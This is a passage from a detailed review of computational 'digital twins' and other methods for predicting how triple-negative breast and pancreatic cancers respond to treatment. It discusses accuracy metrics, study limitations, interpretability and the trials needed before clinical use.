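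They also compared their simulated drug pairs with another group's measurements on the same cell lines. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.16 over all pairs and 0.37 for the groups of pairs that the model rated most highly. Leaving ties aside, this means the model puts two randomly chosen drug pairs in the same order as the measurements 58% of the time overall, and about 68% of the time in the highly rated groups. Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements, since repeats of the same drug-screening experiment often agree only modestly. A ranking of this quality can help a laboratory decide which pairs to test first, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two treatments for one patient.

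Clarke and colleagues consider blocking the proteins MYC and ATR together the most promising combination. MYC drives growth and helps cells detect broken DNA, while ATR helps them cope when DNA copying stalls. In the model, a fast-growing cell that loses both accumulates DNA breaks, joins them wrongly and dies, while a healthy cell is largely unaffected. Records of lung tumours partly fit this explanation. Tumours with low activity of both proteins showed less sign of cell division, but the expected increase in error-prone repair was slight and could have been due to chance (P = 0.065). These tumours had not been treated with the two drugs, so the comparison is more a test of the proposed mechanism than of the treatment itself.

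Fisher's group has used the same approach outside cancer. In *Executable network of SARS-CoV-2-host interaction predicts drug combination treatments*, Howell, Clarke and colleagues (2022) modelled how the COVID-19 virus interacts with human cells. In the commentary *Computational drug repurposing in the age of COVID-19*, Diao, Raza and colleagues (2022) at Harvard Medical School note that laboratory assays confirmed one of the model's predicted drug combinations. This shows that the method can find a combination that works in laboratory tests, but calculating its success rate would also require the number of combinations that failed.

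The group's closest earlier work to the new twins is *Heterogeneity of Myc expression in breast cancer exposes pharmacological vulnerabilities* (Kreuzaler, Clarke and colleagues, 2019), which studied breast tumours that contain some cells with high levels of MYC and others with low levels. High MYC helps a cell outgrow its neighbours but also makes it prone to apoptosis. The group found that the high-MYC cells need Wnt1, a signalling protein that the low-MYC cells supply, to survive. A drug that interrupted this supply might therefore kill the faster-growing cells. A search of a network that represents only one typical cell would miss this option, because the Wnt1 comes from a neighbouring cell.

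Other researchers later re-examined this model in *Trap spaces of multi-valued networks* (2023) and proposed a more reliable way to read its results. A trap space is a set of limits on the nodes' levels that the network cannot leave once it is inside them. Some nodes may keep cycling within those limits, but if the limits hold cell death at its highest level, the modeller can safely predict that the cell dies. Clarke and colleagues instead take the midpoint of a node's range when it does not settle. A death node that swings between 0 and 3 then gets the same value, 1.5, as one that stays between 1 and 2, although a real cell might die in the first case and survive in the second.

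## Other ways to predict how a tumour will respond

The UCL twins predict a tumour's response from its genes and a set of human-written rules. Other groups use scans taken during treatment, records of many earlier patients, or pieces of the tumour kept alive in a laboratory. A method's inputs also limit what it can propose. For example, a scan can show that chemotherapy is failing, but not which protein a new drug should block.

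### Twins fitted to MRI scans

A group at the University of Texas at Austin and MD Anderson Cancer Center builds its twins from differential equations instead of logical rules. Stowers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the response of triple negative breast cancer to neoadjuvant systemic therapy*, divide an MRI scan of the tumour into small blocks and calculate how the number of tumour cells in each block changes. In simplified form, their equation is:

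d*N*/d*t* = spread + *kN*(1 − *N*/*θ*) − *αCN*

*N* is the number of tumour cells in the block, and the spread term moves cells between neighbouring blocks. In the next term, the cells multiply at rate *k*, slowing as their number approaches *θ*, the most the block can hold. The last term removes the cells that the drugs kill. *C* is the amount of drug in the block, and *α* is the drugs' strength against this patient's tumour.

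One type of MRI measures how freely water moves. Tightly packed cells restrict its movement, so the scan gives an estimate of *N*. Another follows an injected dye through the breast and indicates where the blood will carry the drugs. Patients had scans before treatment, after two cycles of chemotherapy and after four. For each patient, the computer finds the values of *k* and *α* that best turn the first scan into the second, then uses them to predict the third.

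Stowers and colleagues tried this at different levels of detail on 138 patients. The simplest version gives the whole tumour one growth rate, while the most detailed gives every block its own, which means fitting a median of 648 numbers per patient. The detailed version matched the second scan better, with a median error of 3 percentage points in the change in total cell number, compared with 19 for the simplest. But it predicted the third scan worse, with an error of 13 points compared with 7, because with so many adjustable numbers it had fitted quirks of the early scans that did not carry over.

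Wu, Lima and Stowers (2025), in *MRI-Based Digital Twins to Improve Treatment Response of Breast Cancer*, used MRI twins to predict pCR in 105 patients with TNBC from ARTEMIS, a trial at MD Anderson. The twins had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.82. This means that if one patient who had pCR and one who did not were picked at random, there would be an 82% chance that the model had given the higher score to the patient with pCR. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

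AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, so an AUC of 0.82 does not mean that the MRI twins were right about 82% of patients. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to three patients who have pCR, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two who do not. There are six ways to pair a patient who has pCR with one who does not, and the model gives the patient with pCR the higher score in four of them, so the AUC is 0.67. The AUC stays the same whatever cut-off doctors choose, but their accuracy can change. If they predict pCR for every score above 0.55, they are right about three of the five patients. If they lower the cut-off to 0.45, they are right about four.

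The 105 patients were also a selected group. According to Stowers and colleagues, ARTEMIS patients went on to the standard second drug, paclitaxel, if their tumours had shrunk by at least 70% after four cycles, while the others received experimental treatments. Wu and colleagues studied people who received paclitaxel, so their group probably included few of the patients whose tumours responded worst. This may have made the test harder, since those patients are the easiest to tell apart from people who will reach pCR. It is also unclear how well the twins would do in patients whose tumours resist treatment from the start, who most need an alternative.

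Wu and colleagues simulated 128 schedules of the same drugs on each twin and chose the best one. The predicted pCR rate rose by 21 to 25 percentage points, or 22 to 26 more patients out of 105. As with the UCL proposals, no patient received the chosen treatment. The twins did reproduce the results of older trials, in which chemotherapy every two weeks worked better than every three. But these were average results, and a model can get an average right while choosing the wrong schedule for many individuals. Picking the best of 128 options also favours schedules whose benefit the model overestimates.

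Christenson and colleagues used similar twins to replan the third and fourth cycles for 50 ARTEMIS patients. The best plans usually gave smaller doses more often. With the total dose unchanged, the twins predicted a median of 18% fewer tumour cells at the end of those cycles. Alternatively, patients could take about 13% less of the drugs for the same predicted response.

These benefits differed between patients. The predicted fall in cell numbers was larger in patients who later had pCR (20%) than in those who did not (15%), but the possible dose reduction was smaller (11% compared with 17%). Taking less of a drug makes little difference when it barely works. Better timing therefore seems to help least where the standard drugs fail, and Christenson and colleagues can simulate only drugs that the patient has already received. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* describes an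 MRI-based breast cancer twin as a proof of concept for treatment planning, but not as evidence that twins can yet predict responses to the full range of targeted drugs or the development of resistance.

The UCL program can simulate a targeted drug that the patient has never taken, but it probably cannot compare weekly doses with doses given every three weeks.

### FarrSight, a statistical twin

FarrSight, a program from the UK company Concr, uses Bayesian statistics, which start with a probability based on earlier evidence and revise it as new evidence comes in. For example, if 40% of similar patients respond to a drug, the odds of a response are 40 to 60. If a patient's tumour has a feature that is twice as common in people who respond as in people who don't, the odds become 80 to 60, or a probability of 57%. FarrSight revises probabilities in this way using many linked measurements, and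 estimates any measurements that are missing.

Griffiths, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal digital twin model outperforms conventional biomarker stratification in pancreatic cancer*, trained their digital twin model on data on 17,633 compounds, 890 cell lines, 335 tumours grown in mice and 190,005 patients with many types of cancer. They then applied it to COMPASS, a trial of two chemotherapy regimens for advanced pancreatic cancer. The outcome was disease control, meaning that the tumour shrank or did not clearly grow.

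For comparison, the team built a conventional biomarker from gene activity in the same patients' tumours. They tested both methods by cross-validation. They split the patients into five groups, trained on four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until every patient had a prediction. In 168 patients with the "classical" subtype of the disease, the two methods did about equally well, with AUCs of 0.60 and 0.59. In the 38 patients with the more aggressive basal-like subtype, FarrSight was right 65.8% of the time and the conventional biomarker 47.4%.

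Those percentages correspond to 25 and 18 patients. Since the disease progressed in 21 of the 38, predicting progression for everyone would have been right 55% of the time. FarrSight was right about four more patients than that, while the conventional biomarker did worse than the guess, so it was easy to beat. Griffiths and colleagues say it probably had too few patients to learn from. The difference between the two AUCs in this group, 0.72 and 0.45, was not statistically significant when the team compared them across the five parts. They describe the findings as preliminary.

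FarrSight also gives each measurement an importance score for each patient. One of the gene groups it ranked highly was labelled "sensory perception of sound". Griffiths and colleagues suggest that tumours may use these genes to sense mechanical forces around them. That could be right, but an importance score shows only that a measurement affected the prediction, not how the genes would help a tumour survive. In a logical network, a reader can trace how genes affect survival link by link.

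The blinded test of October 2026 was stronger evidence. It used patients from PASS-01, another pancreatic cancer trial. Cambridge Enterprise, whose venture arm has invested in Concr, reports that the researchers in Toronto could assess 115 of the trial's 160 patients. FarrSight's AUC was 0.74. Several people at the same Toronto hospital network had co-written the COMPASS paper, so the two sides already had a connection.

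Among patients for whom FarrSight predicted disease control, 76% achieved it, as did 48% of those for whom it predicted failure. Its predictions of failure were right only about half the time, so a doctor who withheld chemotherapy because of them would have denied many patients a treatment that helped them.

The test also offers some evidence on choosing between treatments. PASS-01 assigned its two regimens at random, so some patients happened to receive the one FarrSight favoured for them. These patients had a 26% lower risk of death than the others. Cambridge Enterprise calls this an early sign and gives no margin of error, but this type of comparison could show whether following a program's advice helps people.

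Concr is also studying FarrSight in TNBC. The Health Research Authority's entry for *VISION* describes a retrospective study, funded by Concr, with a target of 100 women who had pCR and 100 who did not. An interim analysis of 94 women used the leave-one-out method, in which the program predicts each patient's result after training on the rest. Concr's team concluded that FarrSight accurately predicts the chance of not achieving pCR.

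Choosing patients by their outcome makes recruitment efficient, but it can change how often a program's predictions of failure are right. Suppose a program correctly identifies 74% of patients who have pCR and 74% of those who do not. In a study with equal numbers of each, its predictions of failure are right 74% of the time. In a clinic where 65% of patients have pCR, roughly the rate with modern immunotherapy, they are right only about 61% of the time.

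### BC-SELECT and gene expression

BC-SELECT also uses statistics, but its designers built synthetic lethality into it. In *Transcriptome-Based Synthetic Lethality Predictions to Improve Targeted Therapy/Immunotherapy Treatment Prioritization*, Kim, Nagy and colleagues (2026) started with the proteins that a drug blocks and searched for partner genes that affect how much a tumour depends on those proteins. For PARP inhibitors, they looked for such pairs in laboratory experiments on cancer cells, then kept those that were also linked to survival in large groups of breast cancer patients and whose genes had similar evolutionary histories. A patient's score combines the activity of the partner genes with that of the drug's target.

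The team tuned the program on 86 patients from three trials, then tested it on 722 patients in what they count as nine other trials. Both test totals include one group of 71 patients twice, because these patients took both olaparib and the immunotherapy drug durvalumab and received a separate score for each. The test covered 651 different patients. The AUCs for predicting pCR ranged from 0.56 to 0.80.

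For PARP inhibitors, the results were uneven:

| Drug added to chemotherapy | Patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Olaparib, with durvalumab | 71 | 0.77 |
| Veliparib | 71 | 0.66 |
| Veliparib, in BrighTNess | 237 | 0.56 |

The largest group had the lowest AUC. Kim and colleagues also calculated scores for 245 BrighTNess patients who had not taken veliparib, and the AUC was 0.51. A score specific to PARP inhibitors should not predict response in people who did not take one, but the AUC in those who did was only slightly higher, at 0.56. The high olaparib result is hard to interpret because those patients also took durvalumab. For each targeted drug, the team reports whichever of two types of gene partnership gave the higher AUC, which biases the results in the program's favour.

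BC-SELECT did better with immunotherapy, with an AUC of 0.78 in 69 patients who took pembrolizumab. But Kim and colleagues say their method cannot predict the response to chemotherapy, the treatment the UCL twins start with, because many chemotherapy drugs affect numerous targets at once.

Kim and colleagues hope that BC-SELECT will help doctors decide which of two available treatments to give first. In two of the three patient groups they studied, tumours with low BRCA1 and BRCA2 activity tended to score lower for veliparib if they scored higher for immunotherapy, so different patients might benefit from each treatment. The program cannot choose between two drugs with the same target.

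### Two other Boolean models of TNBC

Two other studies from 2026 use networks more like Fisher's, though each node can only be on or off. *Precision Therapeutics in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* starts with one general network and removes the links that conflict with a patient's gene expression. For instance, if gene A should activate gene B, but A is high and B is low in the tumour, the program deletes that link. It keeps all the nodes, whereas Clarke and colleagues keep the links and fix the levels of mutated nodes.

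A genetic algorithm then searches for nodes that a treatment could switch on or off to kill the cell. It tries a batch of combinations, keeps the best, and mixes and alters them to produce the next batch. Each combination sets up to eight nodes on or off, and the target is a pattern of 26 nodes that the researchers associate with apoptosis. The search succeeded in 38 of 41 networks, or 92.7%. In the other three, removing links had broken up the network so badly that no combination worked.

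The Boolean model's 92.7% is the share of simulated tumours that the program could push into a state that the researchers had labelled as death. The calculation does not use the 41 patients' actual responses to treatment, so comparing the figure with the UCL twins' 74% does not show which model is better.

The invented repair network shows how little we can learn about accuracy from such a figure. Chemotherapy with both the PARP inhibitor and the drug against K killed the tumours of all three imaginary patients, a success rate of 100%, but that result follows entirely from the rules. The UCL figure that resembles the 92.7% is the share of patients with proposals, 12 of 13, which happens to be 92.3%.

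The researchers also matched the nodes to seven existing drugs, including diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, and dexamethasone, a steroid that many patients already take to prevent allergic reactions to paclitaxel. These are surprising suggestions for TNBC, and neither the network nor the search can show whether they reflect an overlooked weakness of the tumour or a faulty rule.

Monteiro, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computational Modeling with Multi-Level Validation Identifies TK1–VIM*, used a network based on a cancer cell line to look for one pair of targets for TNBC in general. They chose TK1, an enzyme that helps make the building blocks of DNA, and vimentin (VIM), a structural protein that helps cancer cells move and invade. With both switched off, the network's final state matched its own apoptotic state at 99.03% of nodes on average.

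This percentage, too, compares the model with itself, and it depends on how similar the states were to begin with. If a cancerous state already matched the apoptotic one at 95% of nodes, reaching 99% would mean changing only a few. Despite the 99% match, the simulated treatment activated only 56% of the genes that promote apoptosis. The team calculated its narrow margin of error, from 98.79% to 99.26%, using 30 pairs of states in a published model, not data from patients or experiments. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge this and say that laboratory tests must come next.

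Both studies build on earlier work by Sgariglia and colleagues, so a mistake in that work could affect both sets of proposals.

### Organoids and tumours grown in mice

Researchers can also test drugs on living pieces of a patient's tumour. The organoids that Krigel describes take several weeks to grow, and each contains up to thousands of cells. The researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, tested 386 compounds on an organoid that resisted veliparib with platinum chemotherapy. ABT-263, which blocks survival proteins of the Bcl-2 family, was among the promising results. Simulations with Fisher's leukaemia network had also identified this family as a target to combine with imatinib, but the organoid test showed the compound's effect on real human cancer cells.

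The screen also identified drugs that block HSP90, a protein that helps other proteins keep their shape. The team linked this finding to a subset of patients in the I-SPY trial who had responded better to such drugs. But the study did not test whether using organoids to choose treatment improves patients' outcomes. Organoids also have no blood vessels or immune cells.

Eyal-Lubling and colleagues made a more direct comparison with patients, using mice that carried tumours from people in PARTNER. They implanted 67 samples, of which 22 grew and 14 could be passed on to further mice. They tested eight. Each group of mice received the same combination of carboplatin and paclitaxel as the patient whose tumour they carried, with or without olaparib, for 11 weeks.

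In one version of the experiment, the team scaled the doses down by body weight and began treatment 10 to 14 days after implanting the tumour. The results did not reliably separate patients with pCR from the others, partly because some tumours had hardly started to grow. In the other version, the team used higher doses and waited until each tumour reached about 100 mm³ before treating it. This time, tumours shrank only if they came from patients who had pCR, and all four of the team's measures of response separated the two groups.

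That match is impressive, particularly because the mice did not receive the anthracycline that the patients later took. Also, none of the patients without pCR had the most extensive category of remaining cancer, so the experiment had to distinguish complete responses from fairly good ones. But it covered only eight tumours, and the match depended on the choice of dose and starting time.

The team also used the mice to try alternatives on a tumour that chemotherapy had failed to control, as the UCL twins do in simulation. The patient, whose tumour had a BRCA1 mutation, had not responded to carboplatin and paclitaxel, and neither did the matching mice. Every alternative the team tried, including olaparib alone, slowed the tumour's growth in mice. Another tumour resisted most treatments but responded to AZD1775, which blocks WEE1, a protein that gives cells time to repair DNA before they divide.

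Some tumours that responded well grew back quickly once treatment stopped. A simulation that ends when the cell reaches a stable state would miss this regrowth, as would a measurement taken only at surgery.

The method is slow, and in this study about four out of five samples never produced a lasting model. The mice also lack a working immune system, so they cannot show how a tumour would respond to pembrolizumab. A computer twin can be ready much sooner and for many more patients, although its predictions rest on weaker evidence.

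### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The table sets the main results side by side. The outcome and the type of test matter as much as the score.

| Method | Patients | Input | Outcome | Score | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL twins | 31, TNBC | Genetic data | pCR | 74% accuracy | Comparison with known trial results |
| MRI twins, Wu and colleagues | 105, TNBC | MRI scans | pCR | AUC 0.82 | Retrospective, within one trial |
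| FarrSight in COMPASS, Griffiths and colleagues | 38, basal-like pancreatic cancer | Clinical data, DNA and RNA | Disease control | 65.8% accuracy, AUC 0.72 | Cross-validation |
| FarrSight in PASS-01, Cambridge Enterprise | 115, pancreatic cancer | Clinical and genomic data | Disease control | AUC 0.74 | Blinded, scored by outside researchers |
| BC-SELECT for PARP inhibitors, Kim and colleagues | 379, breast cancer | Gene expression | pCR | AUC 0.56–0.77 | Trials not used for tuning |
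| Boolean networks, *Precision Therapeutics in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* | 41, TNBC | Gene expression | Simulated cell death | 92.7% of networks | None against patient outcomes |
| Tumours in mice, Eyal-Lubling and colleagues | 8, mostly TNBC | Living tumour tissue | pCR | Groups separated in one of two designs | Comparison with the same patients |

The number 74 appears twice in the table with different meanings. For the UCL twins, it is the percentage of patients whose outcome the program predicted correctly. For FarrSight in PASS-01, it is the chance of putting a pair of patients in the right order, known as the AUC. The AUC of a yes-or-no prediction is the average of its success rates among patients with and without pCR. If 18 of the 31 UCL patients had pCR, the twins' AUC was between 0.69 and 0.78, depending on which patients the eight errors involved. That range includes FarrSight's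 0.74, but the UCL twins predicted whether breast cancer would disappear, while FarrSight predicted whether pancreatic cancer would stop growing.

The same method can also score very differently in different groups of patients. BC-SELECT's AUC for predicting response to veliparib was 0.66 in one trial and 0.56 in another, so a similar gap between two programs tested in separate trials may not reflect any difference in quality.

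Some methods also have an advantage because they use data collected later. An MRI twin may use a scan taken after two cycles of chemotherapy, which already shows how the tumour is responding. A twin built from a biopsy taken at diagnosis has to predict that response, which is harder but leaves more time to change the treatment. To rank the methods fairly, researchers would have to test them on the same patients, at the same point in treatment and against the same outcome.

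## What is needed before doctors could rely on the twins

Healthcare Today reports that Fisher intends the twins to support existing clinical practice, not replace it, and expects doctors to reject some of their suggestions. A wrong suggestion is less dangerous in this role because a doctor decides whether to follow it.

A doctor's review of the program's suggestions protects patients only if the doctor can recognise a wrong one. Oncologists know the side effects of cancer drugs well and can rule out a treatment that a frail patient would not survive. A drug that is tolerable but useless is much harder to spot, since the doctor would be consulting the program because nobody knew which drug would work.

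### The argument from readable rules

Supporters of symbolic AI reply that doctors can inspect the program's reasoning. Yesil (2026), in *Symbolic AI Digital Twins Guide Cancer Treatment*, writes that oncologists are slow to trust black-box models, which cannot explain why a drug combination would kill a tumour. The twins, by contrast, offer a chain of reasoning that doctors can verify before they change a patient's care. Set out in full, the argument runs:

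1. The program's rules are explicit.
2. Someone can therefore trace each recommendation back to the rules and the patient's data.
3. A doctor can therefore check whether the recommendation makes sense.
4. Doctors will therefore catch the program's errors, and their trust in it will be well founded.

A prediction depends on the logical network's explicit rules and on choices made outside the network, such as which mutations disable a gene, which level represents a course of carboplatin and which final levels count as pCR. Doctors can inspect those choices only if the team publishes them with the network.

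A recommendation is easy to trace in a small network but takes much more work in a large one. The lung cancer network that Clarke and colleagues built has 160 nodes and 360 links, so an average of 2.25 nodes act on each node. A reader working backwards from cell death would have about 5 routes to consider at two links back, 26 at four and 130 at six. Some routes lead to the same nodes, which reduces the work, but feedback loops add to it because the explanation of a node's level can lead back to the node itself.

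A program could give doctors a shorter explanation, such as the smallest change that would reverse its prediction. In the invented repair network, the PARP inhibitor failed in Patient C, whose survival signal K was stuck at 2. The program could report that the drug would have worked if K had been at 1. A doctor can understand that in a few seconds, and the modeller can confirm it by rerunning the network.

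Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made a well-known case for models of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Many tools explain a black box by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. Rudin points out that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, since one that always agreed with the black box could replace it. The twins avoid this problem because the trace is the calculation itself.

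Even so, an oncologist may be unable to judge the trace. A doctor who treats breast cancer every day may have no opinion on whether two repair proteins should be averaged or one should override the other, and the evidence is spread across many research papers. Specialists could audit the rules before the program reached a clinic. Doctors would then check the parts that concern their own patient, such as whether the mutations on the screen match the laboratory report. This division of labour is sensible, but doctors would have to take the rules on trust, as they do with most laboratory tests.

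### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Experiments give little evidence that seeing how a model works helps people catch its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices using a simple formula. Some participants saw how the formula weighted each feature, while others saw only its estimate. Those who saw a short formula were better at working out what it would predict. But participants who could see the workings were worse at noticing when the formula made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

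Oncologists are better prepared than members of the public, and they have more at stake. But the formula in that experiment was far simpler than a tumour network, and doctors would most want a second opinion on unusual cases.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in written cases. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with an explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 if it came with an explanation, but the difference between those two results could easily have been chance.

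The explanations in that study were heat maps laid over X-rays, the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Rudin criticises. A list of rules might have exposed the bias better, but short written reasons may also fail to protect clinicians from bad advice. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), by Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, describes an experiment on choosing antidepressants. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose worse treatments than they did unaided.

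The philosopher Alex John London questions whether doctors should demand explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London notes that doctors have long prescribed effective drugs without knowing how they work, and that persuasive theories have led doctors to adopt treatments that later failed. On this view, careful testing justifies relying on a treatment, and a good explanation is helpful but not required. Olaparib's results in PARTNER support London's point, since the drug had a clear rationale but did not raise the pCR rate.

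Despite London's argument, readable rules are useful because they help researchers find out why a prediction failed. Suppose a twin built on the invented repair network predicts that the cancer cells will die, but the surgeon removes living cancer. A laboratory can check the tissue for unrepaired DNA damage. If it finds little, the cells repaired themselves better than the model assumed, and the modeller should suspect the rule for U. If it finds a lot, the cells survived damage that the model predicted would kill them, and the rule for D is more likely to be wrong. Researchers can learn much less from one wrong prediction by a black box. Readable rules mainly help the people improving the model over many patients, and do little for a doctor choosing a treatment today.

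### Testing predictions on new patients

The twins' 74% accuracy comes from patients whose treatment was already over. In Faa, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer*, a review of programs that analyse microscope slides, there is a useful scale for judging how far such evidence goes. It has six levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| E1 | Small feasibility study with no independent test |
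| E2 | Past patients from one institution |
| E3 | Past patients from several institutions, with no clear independent test of a fixed model |
| E4 | A fixed model tested on an independent group of past patients |
| E5 | Evaluation on patients as they are treated |
| E6 | Proof that using the program changes care and improves patients' outcomes |

PARTNER recruited patients at many hospitals, so the twins are at E3 unless the team fixed the model before comparing it with the patients' results. If the team did, the twins could qualify for E4, and FarrSight's blinded test in pancreatic cancer would too. Few programs have gone further. Faa and colleagues know of no prospective trial that has proved the clinical value of a slide-reading program for TNBC. When the Institute of Cancer Research announced its own TNBC project, it said that no licensed platform used a tumour's molecular data to predict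 its response to drugs.

To reach E5, Fisher's team would have to freeze everything that affects a prediction, including the network, the procedure for entering mutations and the cut-off for pCR. They would then make a prediction for each new patient before surgery and lodge it with someone outside the team. Afterwards, an independent statistician would compare the predictions with the pathologists' reports. This would not put patients at risk, because their doctors would not see the predictions and would treat them as usual.

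The European cancer research organisation EORTC (2024) describes an observational study of this general kind for FarrSight in triple-negative breast cancer. The study involves Concr, Durham University, The Institute of Cancer Research and the Royal Marsden Hospital. Such a study can measure how often a program predicts correctly, but not whether patients do better when doctors act on its advice.

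The comparison should include the information doctors already have. Pathologists can use an ordinary stained slide to estimate what share of the tissue around a tumour's cells is occupied by immune cells. Faa and colleagues report that a value of 10% or less is associated with a lower chance of pCR. The twins would be worth using in the clinic only if they improved on predictions from this estimate, the tumour's size and the state of the lymph nodes. They might do so even if they were only modestly accurate on their own, provided they correctly predicted the outcomes that the other measures missed.

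The new patients should also come from varied backgrounds. According to Faa and colleagues, TNBC makes up 19% of breast cancers in Black women and 9–11% in other groups. Genetic databases contain data mostly from people of European ancestry, so laboratories more often find variants of unknown effect in everyone else. If modellers left these variants out, these patients' twins would be less complete, and an overall accuracy figure could hide the difference.

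### What happened when trials matched drugs to genes

Even if the twins accurately predicted the results of chemotherapy, the extra treatments would still be untested. Oncologists have tried choosing drugs by tumour genetics, and in two randomised trials, drugs that seemed well matched to the tumour often failed.

The first was SHIVA, which Le Tourneau, Delord and colleagues (2015) describe in *Molecularly targeted therapy based on tumour molecular profiling versus conventional therapy for advanced cancer*. They enrolled 741 people in France with many types of advanced cancer, for whom standard treatment had failed. Of these, 293 had a tumour change that matched an available targeted treatment. Published rules linked each change to a drug. For example, patients with certain changes in the PI3K/AKT/mTOR growth pathway were to receive everolimus, which blocks mTOR.

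The investigators randomly assigned 195 patients to the matched drug or to a treatment their doctor chose. Half of the patients on matched drugs had got worse or died within 2.3 months, compared with 2.0 months in the other group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which this happened, was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.19. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Severe side effects occurred in 43% of patients on matched drugs and 35% of the other group.

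SHIVA bears on the argument from readable rules, because any doctor could have followed its reasoning from mutation to pathway to drug. Fisher's team could fairly reply that its twins are a response to this failure. SHIVA's rules used one alteration at a time, whereas a network can show that a second pathway will keep the cell alive when a drug blocks the first. SHIVA's patients had also already had several treatments, so their tumours may have been harder to control than newly diagnosed ones. These are good reasons to test the twins, but we cannot predict the result from them.

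The SAFIR02-BREAST trial was more encouraging for some patients. André, Filleron and colleagues (2022), in *Genomics to select treatment for patients with metastatic breast cancer*, profiled the tumours of 1,462 patients without raised HER2. This trial and a related one randomly assigned 238 patients to a matched targeted drug or to continued chemotherapy. Across all 238, the matched drugs did not clearly delay the cancer's progress (hazard ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.06).

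The investigators also ranked each match on ESCAT, a European scale for the strength of the evidence linking an alteration to a drug. Levels I and II require evidence from patients with the same type of cancer. The hazard ratio was 0.41 for matches at these levels, a large benefit, and 1.15 for weaker matches, which showed no sign of benefit. Much of the success came from olaparib, which worked well in the 49 patients with inherited BRCA mutations, a match doctors already knew well.

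Proposals like the twins' belong in level IV of ESCAT, which covers evidence from before any test in patients. Its lower half, IV-B, is for matches that only a computer has predicted. Laboratory tests on cells or mice could raise a proposal to IV-A. The SAFIR02 results are a reason not to give patients drugs on evidence of this strength outside a trial, but they do not show that every such match is wrong. Olaparib for BRCA carriers, for example, was once supported only by laboratory work.

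Unlike either trial, the American study I-PREDICT built drug combinations for individual patients, as the twins might. Sicklick, Kato and colleagues (2019) report in *Molecular profiling of cancer patients enables personalized combination therapy* that 49% of those who agreed to take part received a personalised treatment. Patients did better when their drugs covered a larger share of their tumour's alterations. But the study had no randomised comparison group, and tumours with few alterations are easier to cover and may also be easier to treat.

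### A randomised comparison

In a trial of the twins, researchers could sequence every patient's tumour and run a twin for each patient. They would then decide at random whose doctors received the program's suggestions. The two groups would be alike at the start, so a later difference in their health would probably be due to the advice. Pathologists would assess the tissue without knowing which group a patient was in, as they did in PARTNER.

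A trial of the twins would need many patients because the advice would change treatment for only some of them. Suppose that 65% of patients reach pCR with standard care, that the twins give a usable suggestion for 30% of patients, and that following it raises the pCR rate in those patients by 20 percentage points. The rate in the whole group would rise by only 6 points, to 71%. A trial would need about 1,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase.

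The researchers could instead randomise only the patients for whom the twins predict failure and suggest an available drug. If the suggestion raised pCR in this group from 45% to 65%, about 190 patients would be enough, but the team would have to sequence around 630 tumours to find them. PARTNER recruited more patients than that, so a trial of this size is feasible, though it would take years and many hospitals.

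A positive result would not show that the twins had chosen well. If the extra drug helped patients of every kind, a program that suggested it at random would also beat standard care. The trial needs a third group to separate the value of the choice from that of the drug. Patients in this group would receive an extra drug from the same list, chosen in a simpler way. For example, a panel of specialists might choose it after reading the patient's mutation report, as many cancer centres already do.

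As the main measure, pCR would give an early answer, but among BRCA carriers in PARTNER it did not reflect the apparent survival benefit from olaparib. Yesil asks for proof that twin-guided treatment keeps patients progression-free for longer without adding unsafe side effects. In early breast cancer, the equivalent would be event-free survival, which requires several more years of follow-up.

### Pembrolizumab and other changes in treatment

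Before any such trial, the team would have to update the twins to account for pembrolizumab, which was not part of PARTNER's regimen. Faa and colleagues note that in early disease doctors give the drug regardless of how much PD-L1, a protein cancer cells use to hold back immune cells, the tumour carries. In metastatic disease, doctors use PD-L1 to select patients.

KEYNOTE-522 shows how much this could affect the predictions. In the trial's first analysis, *Pembrolizumab for Early Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (2020), Schmid, Cortes and colleagues reported pCR in 64.8% of patients given pembrolizumab plus chemotherapy and 51.2% of those given chemotherapy alone. A twin that predicted the effect of chemotherapy perfectly would predict failure for 49 of 100 patients like those in the trial. If adding pembrolizumab turned 14 of these failures into complete responses and did not prevent a complete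 response in any other patient, 29% of the twin's predictions of failure would be wrong. Those 14 patients might then receive an extra drug they did not need.

To identify those 14, the team would have to add immune cells to the network and set up the new nodes with data on each patient's immune cells. It would then need to test the expanded network on a new group of patients.

Other treatments may follow, such as antibody–drug conjugates, which Faa and colleagues list among the main types of treatment for TNBC. These attach a chemotherapy drug to an antibody, which carries it to cells with a particular protein on their surface. A modeller would have to represent both the amount of that protein and the cell's sensitivity to the drug. A model of this kind needs regular revision to stay useful, but each substantial revision makes the evidence gathered on the previous version less applicable.

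### Finding safe doses

Most of the proposals would add a drug to a treatment that is already hard on the body, and drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together. *Hepatotoxicity with Combination of Vemurafenib and Ipilimumab* (2013), a letter by Ribas, Hodi and colleagues, describes an early trial of two approved melanoma drugs. Vemurafenib is a targeted drug, and ipilimumab, like pembrolizumab, releases a brake on immune cells. The investigators stopped the trial because the combination damaged patients' livers.

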